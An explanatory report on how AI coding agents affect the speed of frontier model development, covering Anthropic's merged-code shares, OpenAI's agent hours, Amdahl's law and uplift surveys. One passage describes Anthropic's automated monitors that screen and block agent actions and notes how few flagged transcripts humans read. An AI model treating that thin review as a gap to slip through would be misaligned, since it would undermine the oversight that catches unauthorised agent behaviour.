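# How AI coding tools affect the pace of frontier model releases and development

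## What does "pace" mean, and where does code enter the making of a model?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable available, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2025 their engineers have handed more and more of their programming to coding agents, which are language models that read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's agent is Claude Code, and OpenAI's is Codex. The companies sell these tools and also use them to build their next models. This could create a loop in which better models speed up programming and so help the companies build even better models sooner.

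The published numbers do not fit a simple version of that loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024 (merged code has passed review and joined a project's main codebase). Nobody reports models improving eight times as fast. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that weighed most in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).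 Even so, the gap between eight and two is large, partly because "pace" is used for different things and partly because of arithmetic.

### Three speeds

Code output is the amount of code engineers merge in a given time. Release cadence is the number of days between successive releases, under a stated rule for what counts as a release. Capability progress is how quickly the models improve, for instance in points per year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI produces this index by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. Any of these three measures can change while the others stay the same.

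Code output is the easiest measure to inflate. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, notes that an AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and that easier coding leads people to take on projects they would never have written by hand. His examples from METR include building a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even valuable code may do nothing for a model's abilities. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the service more reliable for customers but did not change the models.

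Release cadence depends on how a developer divides its progress into releases. A company whose models gain 15 index points a year can publish that gain as two releases of 7.5 points or five releases of 3, and it will look much faster with five. It can also hold models back, so its public releases may not reflect its latest gains in capability. The Indian Express lists three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that the company had not released when METR's assessment came out in November.

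Capability progress can speed up without faster programming, through a larger training run or a good idea. In April 2026, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI began rising faster with Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It based this on interviews with the people involved, and acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public.

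### From data to product

Anthropic divides the work of making a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). The work alternates between the two over a series of stages, and coding matters far more in some stages than in others.

Work on a model begins with data and infrastructure. Engineers collect and filter text, generate artificial examples, and write the software that splits one training job across thousands of chips and restarts it after a failure. Most of this is programming, so a coding agent shortens it. Gathering new data from the real world is harder to speed up, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, lists it among the potential bottlenecks.

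Meanwhile, researchers try out ideas on small models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding matters most in the design stage, because someone has to write and debug a test before it can run. Running it then takes computing power and time. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that "researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work". Humans still mostly choose the ideas, and it is hard to choose well from small tests alone, because some methods that fail at small scale work at large scale.

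The large training run comes next and produces the base model. It occupies a cluster of chips for weeks or months, depending on how much computation the plan calls for and how many chips the developer has. Writing code faster changes neither, though code still has some effect, because more efficient training software gets more out of each chip and a software fault can halt the run. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, which would normally have taken two to three days. Savings of this kind do more to prevent delays than to shorten the schedule.

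Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Staff train it on worked examples and on tasks that a program can score. Each of these tasks needs code for setup and grading, so coding speed limits how many a team can build, while computing power limits how long the model can train on them. People still have to decide what behaviour they want. A developer can repeat post-training on the same base model, so one large pre-training run can lead to several releases.

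Evaluation and safety testing come before release. Agents can write test software quickly, but many of the tests still take hours or days to run. When Anthropic lent an early snapshot of Mythos Preview to outside testers, the tasks in automated AI research took so long that the testers could fit in only a limited number of experiments. Someone must then weigh the results, and writing code faster does not speed up that judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its research staff. It relied mainly on a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy and drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work.

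A developer with a working model still has to decide whether to release it. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to give one only to selected partners because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The last stage is the product, which includes the app, the programming interface and the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). This is ordinary software, which a team can change every day without changing the model. Coding speed is the main limit here until human code review becomes a bottleneck, which Anthropic says has already happened across the company. If most of the coding happens at the beginning and end of the process, with a long wait on the chips in between, faster coding should affect products early and base models later or only weakly.

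AI coding tools at first only saved programmers typing, but they have since taken on more of the work. GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool introduced in 2021, would finish a line or propose a short snippet as the programmer wrote. From 2023, Anthropic's staff could ask a chatbot for a piece of code, copy the answer into an editor and run it themselves. Coding agents took over these steps in 2025, the year Anthropic launched Claude Code as a research preview. An agent edits whole files, runs the program and corrects what fails. By mid-2026, Anthropic's agents were delegating hours of work to other agents, so one engineer might direct a group of them. What "coding" covers has therefore changed, because an agent that launches an experiment, monitors it and charts the outcome is also helping to run and analyze experiments.

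### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who in 1967 considered how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, evnm explains it with a recipe. A cook chops vegetables for 15 minutes and roasts them for 45. Pre-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, which is 15 times faster, but the whole meal still takes 46 minutes instead of 60, which is only 1.3 times faster.

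In general,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of elapsed time that coding took before the new tools, and s is how many times faster the coding now goes. Take an invented project of 100 days, 40 of them spent coding, so that p = 0.4, and let s = 8. The 40 days shrink to 5, the other 60 stay as they were, and the project takes 65 days, for an overall speed-up of 1.54. If coding took no time at all, the project would still need 60 days, and the speed-up would stop at 1.67. To double the overall speed with s = 8, coding must have filled about 57% of the time to begin with. For the whole project to go eight times faster, it would have to have consisted of nothing but coding.

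| Share of time spent coding (p) | Coding 2× faster | Coding 8× faster | Coding instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

The result changes more down the table, as p varies, than across it, but no frontier developer publishes p. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking how researchers divide their time, though they admit that this takes more effort than counting staff or chips. Without such data, Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. That is roughly the median of what people tell him they find reasonable, and he considers it substantially uncertain. His figure is also a share of working hours, whereas the p in the formula is a share of elapsed time. The two can differ a good deal, since a researcher whose experiment runs overnight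 may spend the next morning coding something else, and coding faster doesn't make a large training run finish sooner. p is probably lower for the whole path from data to release than for one researcher's week.

Anthropic's eightfold figure can't safely be used as s either, because it measures output, which is speed multiplied by time, and the time people spend coding may have changed. Kwa works through both directions, starting from his figure of half of work time spent on coding. If Anthropic's staff now spend only 17% of their time on code, because other work has become the constraint, they must be coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much. If they now spend 95% of their time on code, a speed-up of about 4.2 is enough.

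Kwa also finds a limit to the formula. Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, so each piece of code requires the usual amount of planning, meetings and analysis. Under that assumption, people who spent half their time coding could at most double their output of everything, including code, even if coding became instantaneous. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either the mix has changed or much of the added code is padding. Kwa infers that code can partly substitute for other kinds of research work, but he allows that some of the code may be verbose or barely useful, which would make the real gain smaller. Without internal data, it is hard to say how much of the increase each explanation accounts for.

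The ceiling in the formula may be less rigid than it looks, because researchers who can code a test in minutes may run many small experiments instead of one large one. Forethought is uncertain how far small experiments can replace large ones. In an online debate on AI forecasting, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor grants that an excellent choice of experiments could make up for some slowness in running them, but insists that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process.

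Reorganisation also changes p. In the invented project, coding fell from 40 days out of 100 to 5 out of 65, or about 8% of the time, so even instantaneous coding would save only five more days. Further gains have to come from the other 60 days. Anthropic has begun to speed up one part of that work, code review, by having an automated reviewer read every proposed change before it merges.

Even a correct value for p would give only the time needed to finish the same piece of work, not the rate at which models improve, because research tends to get harder as the easier gains run out. Anthropic expects that, all else equal, doubling the rate of progress would take "far more than a doubling" of headcount or hourly productivity.

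## How do frontier developers use their own coding models?

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the tools they describe. METR's assessment is the main outside check, and it covers only Anthropic. The companies also measure different things. Anthropic has published a share of merged code and a share of research work, while OpenAI has mostly published running time, spending and success rates.

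Frontier developers are unlikely to publish much more detail about how they use their own coding models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's assessment in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

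### Anthropic's merged code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic measures this share in lines merged into production and counts a line as Claude's only if it can trace the line to Claude. The remainder includes some lines Claude wrote that Anthropic couldn't trace, as well as files generated by ordinary programs. People therefore typed less than a fifth of the merged code, though Anthropic doesn't say how much less.

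Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more. Their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which the stricter 80% figure, based on a count, leaves out. A higher share is plausible for that kind of code, since a researcher who wants to plot last night's results can ask for a script, use it once and delete it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explains the difference but puts the looser number in the headline. By August, Anthropic's Risk Report was vaguer. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it credits Claude with a "large majority" of the code merged into production.

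*When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per Anthropic engineer against two different baselines. The introduction compares today's output with that of 2021 to 2025, while a later passage compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The two figures can't both be exact. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline and should give a smaller multiple. The 2024 baseline is better because that was the last year in which people still wrote nearly all the code themselves.

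The increase began when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and it accelerated in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. This timing supports Anthropic's view that the agents caused the increase. It doesn't show that the extra lines were useful, so Anthropic's caveat about the eightfold figure still applies. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding, but models can still write more code than necessary.

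Together, the two figures suggest that the leaders' 90% may be closer to the truth than 80%, even for merged code. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them written by hand. Eight times as much is 800 lines, of which Claude wrote at least 640. That leaves up to 160 lines a day that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude, which is more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to type more code now than they did before they had agents, and one employee reports not having written any for about five months. Much of the unattributed code is probably machine-generated files, or work by Claude that the tracking missed. This estimate is rough because the eightfold figure describes a typical engineer, while the 80% describes the whole codebase.

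### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Counting lines of code misses most of what a researcher does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader prototype measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, including work that doesn't involve code.

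Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale that the index uses. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. To reach AL5, a system would have to find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

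Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5. Mint reports that the AL4 share was less than 1% in February, while *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, puts it at 1% in March. The two figures are compatible, and both imply that the rise took about half a year.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work. That figure includes the 26% that Claude leads, although "also" could suggest that the two are separate. Added together, they would exceed 100%, and Mint reports that AI either collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work. Claude therefore does large portions under close direction in roughly 65% of the work, and little or nothing in less than 10%.

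Anthropic used its own Claude models to make these ratings of Claude from internal records such as Slack messages and other documents, so the ratings depend on what employees happened to write down. If someone spends an hour steering an agent and then posts "Claude fixed the data loader", the record makes the work look more autonomous than it was. Thinking and conversation may leave no record at all.

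Close direction (AL3) shades gradually into supervision (AL4), so if much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a large part of it into AL4. The jump from 1% to 26% is good evidence that people are directing the work less closely, but it doesn't mean that Claude's contribution has grown 26-fold.

METR's account fits this reading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR conducted its assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff, who said the process advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. Their description is consistent with the 26% figure, because a person still writes the prompt and supervises at AL4. However, METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

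### OpenAI's research intern

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said the model had helped to create itself. This is possible because a developer has working early versions of a model before release and can use them to work on the tools for its later training and testing. But "helped" could describe anything from finding a bug in a training script to designing the training.

Seven months later, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met a goal set the previous autumn, to have an "automated research intern" by September. OpenAI uses this term for a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

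The definition doesn't specify a success rate, and it allows a person to step in. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Human interns need steering too, so the label isn't unfair, but the definition is easier to meet than the label suggests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Most tasks that would fill a researcher's working day therefore still needed help or failed, and the "few days" in the definition of the intern is longer still. The claim is believable if it means that agents sometimes manage tasks of that length with a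 person guiding them. These figures do not support a stronger version, in which a researcher hands over three days of work and comes back to a finished result.

OpenAI may also have trouble measuring success. For the September report, it had an AI classifier judge the sessions and estimate how long a human would have needed. OpenAI kept only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which is sensible but probably excludes some of the most open-ended research, where nobody can say for weeks whether an answer was right.

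Success also varies widely by type of work. In October, agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run for signs of trouble, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). Some coding tasks are therefore much harder for agents than non-coding tasks such as monitoring.

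### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so this is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time.

Running time is an input, so an agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours solving the problem. An agent that monitors a training run overnight can add many hours while doing very little. The 3.1 figure therefore doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people, but it does show that using them has become routine.

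The value of OpenAI researchers' usage has also risen quickly, measured at the prices outside customers pay rather than at the company's own costs. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. By October, OpenAI put the median at $2,400, up 62% from September, and the 90th percentile at $23,000, up 105%. OpenAI concludes that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead. They did from September to October, but the 90th percentile was nearly 12 times the median in mid-August and a little under 10 times in October. If OpenAI measured both periods in the same way, the relative gap was wider in the summer.

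For the September report, OpenAI counted anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", so these averages include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The counts also miss some usage because staff keep changing the tools they work with.

OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, by type of research activity. It used a list from Epoch AI with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure took the largest share. By August, usage had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction. People may be keeping the planning for themselves, but token counts will always make planning look small because a plan uses far fewer tokens than the code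 that follows from it.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025. Codex use grew over the same period, but OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot too. More computing power would allow more experiments even if researchers still wrote all their code by hand.

### Google's share of new code

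Google has put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25%, later at 50% and then at 75%. From the first figure to the last, the ratio of AI-written to human-written code rose ninefold, from one AI-written line for every three human-written lines to three for every one.

The 75% may not be comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because new code does not necessarily mean lines merged into production. An autocomplete system that finishes lines people have begun and an agent that writes a whole file from a one-sentence request can both raise the share. A company-wide percentage is even less informative about frontier models in particular, because Google's programmers also maintain products such as Search and Maps, and most of that work has no part in training a model.

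### A working day

At both companies, people still choose the goals. Anthropic compares the range of tasks to the stages of a career. A new employee gets a defined job, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Claude now handles defined jobs and can often find its own method when someone gives it a goal. Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals.

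A researcher might therefore spend a day investigating why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. One agent goes through the logs, another writes a smaller version of the test, and a third watches a training run that began the evening before. Some of these agents start other agents and give them work. She reads the results as they arrive, drops a line of inquiry that looks unpromising, and corrects an agent that has misunderstood the question. If she then needs to change the shared codebase, an automated reviewer reads the change, and a colleague also reads it when one has time.

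OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more AI agents at once, including agents started by other agents, and the number is increasing. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents do too much for people to read it all, so an automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. A separate system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. People see about 50 of them. Both systems look for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. To check the quality of the work,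 Anthropic depends on code review and on the person who assigned the task.

Colleagues also ask each other for less help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic. These changes are more convincing evidence than token counts, because people presumably stop asking for help only when they can get it elsewhere. One employee quoted by Anthropic regrets that Claude, though faster, doesn't create the small debts that favours between colleagues did. Another describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

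Anthropic has tried to measure how close its models are to automating the judgement that researchers still supply. It took 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

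Anthropic had deliberately selected cases in which the researchers chose poorly. When it ran the same test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time. A model that improves on a researcher's poor choices is still useful, but the researcher has to recognize when to rely on it.

### Work that suits agents

The best-documented case from a product team is Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that he had landed 259 pull requests (proposed changes that a team reviews before merging) in thirty days, and that Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, had written every line. A year earlier, by his account, Claude worked for only seconds or minutes at a time and struggled to write basic terminal commands.

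Cherny's total comes to almost nine pull requests a day, weekends included. Together, they added about 40,000 lines and removed about 38,000, or roughly 150 of each per pull request. The codebase grew by only about 2,000 lines in the month, about a twentieth of the number added.

This work suited an agent for several reasons. The changes were small enough for one person to understand. Claude Code is ordinary software, so a developer can test a new version immediately, without waiting for a training run. Cherny also knew the product as well as anyone and was well placed to spot a bad change. However, he is not a typical user, and he had an obvious interest in his own tool looking good. His month shows what an expert can do under favourable conditions, and it would be rash to expect the same from an average engineer at Anthropic, let alone elsewhere.

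The 800 fixes to Anthropic's API in April 2026 suited Claude for a different reason. The work was tedious and required keeping a lot of unfamiliar code in mind, which Anthropic says people find hard. Success was also easy to measure by whether the errors became rarer. Engineers had long put this work off, so finishing it did not shorten Anthropic's schedule.

A clear score also helps coding models with research tasks. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude can rewrite and time the code any number of times. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient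 the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, and the comparison between models is more informative.

Agents have also run a whole research project, though within narrow limits. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor's own performance set the floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set the ceiling. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

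However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale. The second limitation matters most for the pace of development. Agents can quickly improve a score, but developers want methods that work on their largest models, and each test at that scale takes a lot of computing power. Agents are best suited to research problems where a small-scale test predicts the result at full scale, and it is often hard to know in advance which problems those are.

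### The published measures

| Developer and date | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production that Claude wrote | Attribution software with gaps |
| Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more | Claude's share of code, including scripts and experiments | Public estimate |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines merged per engineer per day | Internal count |
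| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development that Claude leads | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | About 30,000 | Agents running at any one time on one platform | Internal count |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 to 1 | Agent running time against human working time in research | Internal usage data |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $2,400 a day | Median researcher's agent usage at list prices | Internal usage data |
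| OpenAI, October 2026 | 35% | Tasks of four to eight human hours that agents finish alone | Internal estimate |
| Google | 25%, then 50%, then 75% | AI-generated share of new code | Company statements |

This table can't be used to rank the companies because its figures measure different things. Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% are shares of different totals, and a company could raise either share by generating more low-value code. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work and OpenAI's 3.1 is a ratio of hours, so converting one into the other would require knowing how much work an agent does in an hour. Comparing Anthropic's 30,000 agents with OpenAI's ratio would require a corresponding staff count.

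The success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report for their agents are not directly comparable. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, while OpenAI reports a figure of 35%. Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended the problem is, whereas OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need. The most open-ended tasks are not necessarily the longest, since an open-ended question can take twenty minutes and a well-defined job can take all day. Each company also relies on its own AI system to judge success. A fair comparison would require giving both companies' agents the same tasks and grading them by the same rules.

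## How much faster does the developers' own work go?

Uplift is how many times faster people do the same work with AI than without it. It shows how much time the developers save, which counts of merged code and agents' success rates do not. The best-documented estimates come from Anthropic and range from a little under 2 to about 12. Much of the spread arises because some figures are researchers' guesses about their own output, while others are estimates for the whole company.

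### The missing comparison

Uplift is the difference between how fast developers work with AI and how fast they would have worked without it. The cleanest way to measure it is an experiment that randomly assigns who may use AI on which task, as METR has done with programmers elsewhere. Anthropic's published figures don't come from such a trial. Running one would mean taking Claude away from people with deadlines, and someone who hasn't written code by hand for five months is a poor substitute for a researcher from 2024. Comparing the company with its own past is not much better, because over two years a company also hires people, buys chips and moves on to different problems.

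AI coding tools also change what people choose to do. Anthropic presents Claude's 800 API fixes, for example, as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If Claude did in a month what would have taken a person four years, the uplift is 48, but that figure doesn't measure time saved, because nobody was going to spend four years on the fixes. Presumably they weren't worth that much of an engineer's time.

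The same thing happens on a smaller scale every day. Suppose a researcher used to make two charts a week, at three hours each. With an agent, each chart takes her 20 minutes, so she makes ten in three hours and 20 minutes. She saves two hours and 40 minutes a week, because she used to spend six hours on charts. Measured against the 30 hours that ten charts would have taken by hand, the saving would be almost 27 hours. That figure overstates her gain because, although the eight extra charts have some value, she never thought any of them was worth three hours.

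A survey can count those eight charts fully, partly or not at all, depending on its wording. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff could answer that they get, for example, "20-40% more done in the same time", and under that wording all ten charts count as more done. The survey also asked what effect AI had had twelve months earlier, so people had to remember a difference they had probably never measured.

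In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked about the value of people's work instead, which should give the extra charts less weight. Respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They retrospectively estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers to related questions mostly agreed, and METR found serious anomalies in only 3% of cases. That rules out careless form-filling but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate what AI does for them. METR's early look at respondents' public output suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

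### What Anthropic's researchers report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless, which in principle excludes both the API fixes and the eight extra charts. This is hard to estimate, though, because respondents have to work out which projects they would have done without AI, guess how long each would have taken by hand, and ignore everything else they did that month.

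Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat less than fourfold. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question included, and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster. This is a weaker claim than a fourfold median, because many other staff could be gaining much less.

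An earlier Anthropic survey suggests that the gains, or at least people's estimates of them, vary widely. According to a thread quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. A gap like that appears when a few people give very large answers. For example, answers of 1.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 have a median of 2 but a mean of 3.2, because the 8 makes up half the total. The thread's author suspects that the self-reports are inflated.

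The meaning of "four times as much output" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety research group, describes a strict interpretation. Under it, Anthropic would be equally happy with its present situation or with one in which nobody had AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour without tiring. That speedup would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. The essay calls an uplift of this kind very unlikely and says that, if it were real, advanced AI should be expected much sooner. A respondent who ticks "4x" may only mean that she gets through four times as many experiments, which is easier to believe.

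The reported numbers have since grown. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express gives 12 as the average, while Infobae gives it as the upper end. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. If the research teams really were working 12 times as fast, something other than their work must be limiting how fast the models improve, since METR found that pace had only about doubled.

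Anthropic also sells the tool that its staff are rating, and employees who like the product and own a share of the company are not neutral judges of it. Tom's Hardware notes that the figures in Anthropic's June essay are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. This doesn't make the poll dishonest, and Anthropic itself volunteered the reasons for doubting it.

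### Tests of particular skills

Tests avoid the problem of self-assessment, but each covers only a small part of a researcher's job. For example, Mythos Preview made small-model training code run 52 times faster, but it is very unlikely to do the same for real training runs. Specialists have presumably been tuning Anthropic's production code for years, and rewriting can't make a program 52 times faster if it already uses a fair share of the chips' capacity.

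Mythos Preview's result is 13 times the fourfold speed-up expected of a skilled person in one working day, but someone with a month would get further. The test shows that Claude can outdo a day of skilled work when the goal is fixed and a program can check each attempt. The uplift for such work must be large, since a person only has to set the task up. The test doesn't measure how much of a researcher's week consists of such work.

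Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. In Anthropic's next-step test, the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. Anthropic doesn't report how common detours are in ordinary research. If these rates hold generally, the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if more than about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours.

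Hindsight biases both results. On the first set of moments, the judge knew that the human's choice had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. On the second set, hindsight favoured the human. The numbers are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much time a model's advice would save.

OpenAI's data come from its researchers' actual work rather than an artificial setting. The uplift they imply depends heavily on how much work it takes to complete the tasks that agents can't finish alone. In October, these were still 65% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

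In a hypothetical example, a task would take a researcher six hours by hand. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes her one hour. In 35% of cases the agent succeeds alone. In another 35% it succeeds with two hours of her help, so she spends three hours in total. In the remaining 30% it fails and she does the task by hand, so she spends seven. On average she spends 3.5 hours, an uplift of about 1.7. If she could never rescue a failing agent, the average would rise to 4.9 hours and the uplift would fall to 1.2. She is six times faster when the agent succeeds alone, and those may be the cases she remembers when she answers a survey.

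This calculation counts only her own time. She can work on something else while the agent runs, so the task may take longer from start to finish but still take less of her time. The calculation also assumes she notices every failure. If she misses one and builds on a wrong result, she may lose more time than the agent saved her.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic also estimates the speed of its research as a whole, because its safety policy treats a sharp acceleration as a danger in itself. Its first attempts focused instead on whether AI could replace a researcher. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could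 replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts the conclusion but judges the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer available to the 16 staff surveyed was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether they all saw a 40% chance or a 1% chance. Five of them at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they had meant. One of the five never directly answered the original question. Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR thought this might have nudged them towards rating the model as less capable.

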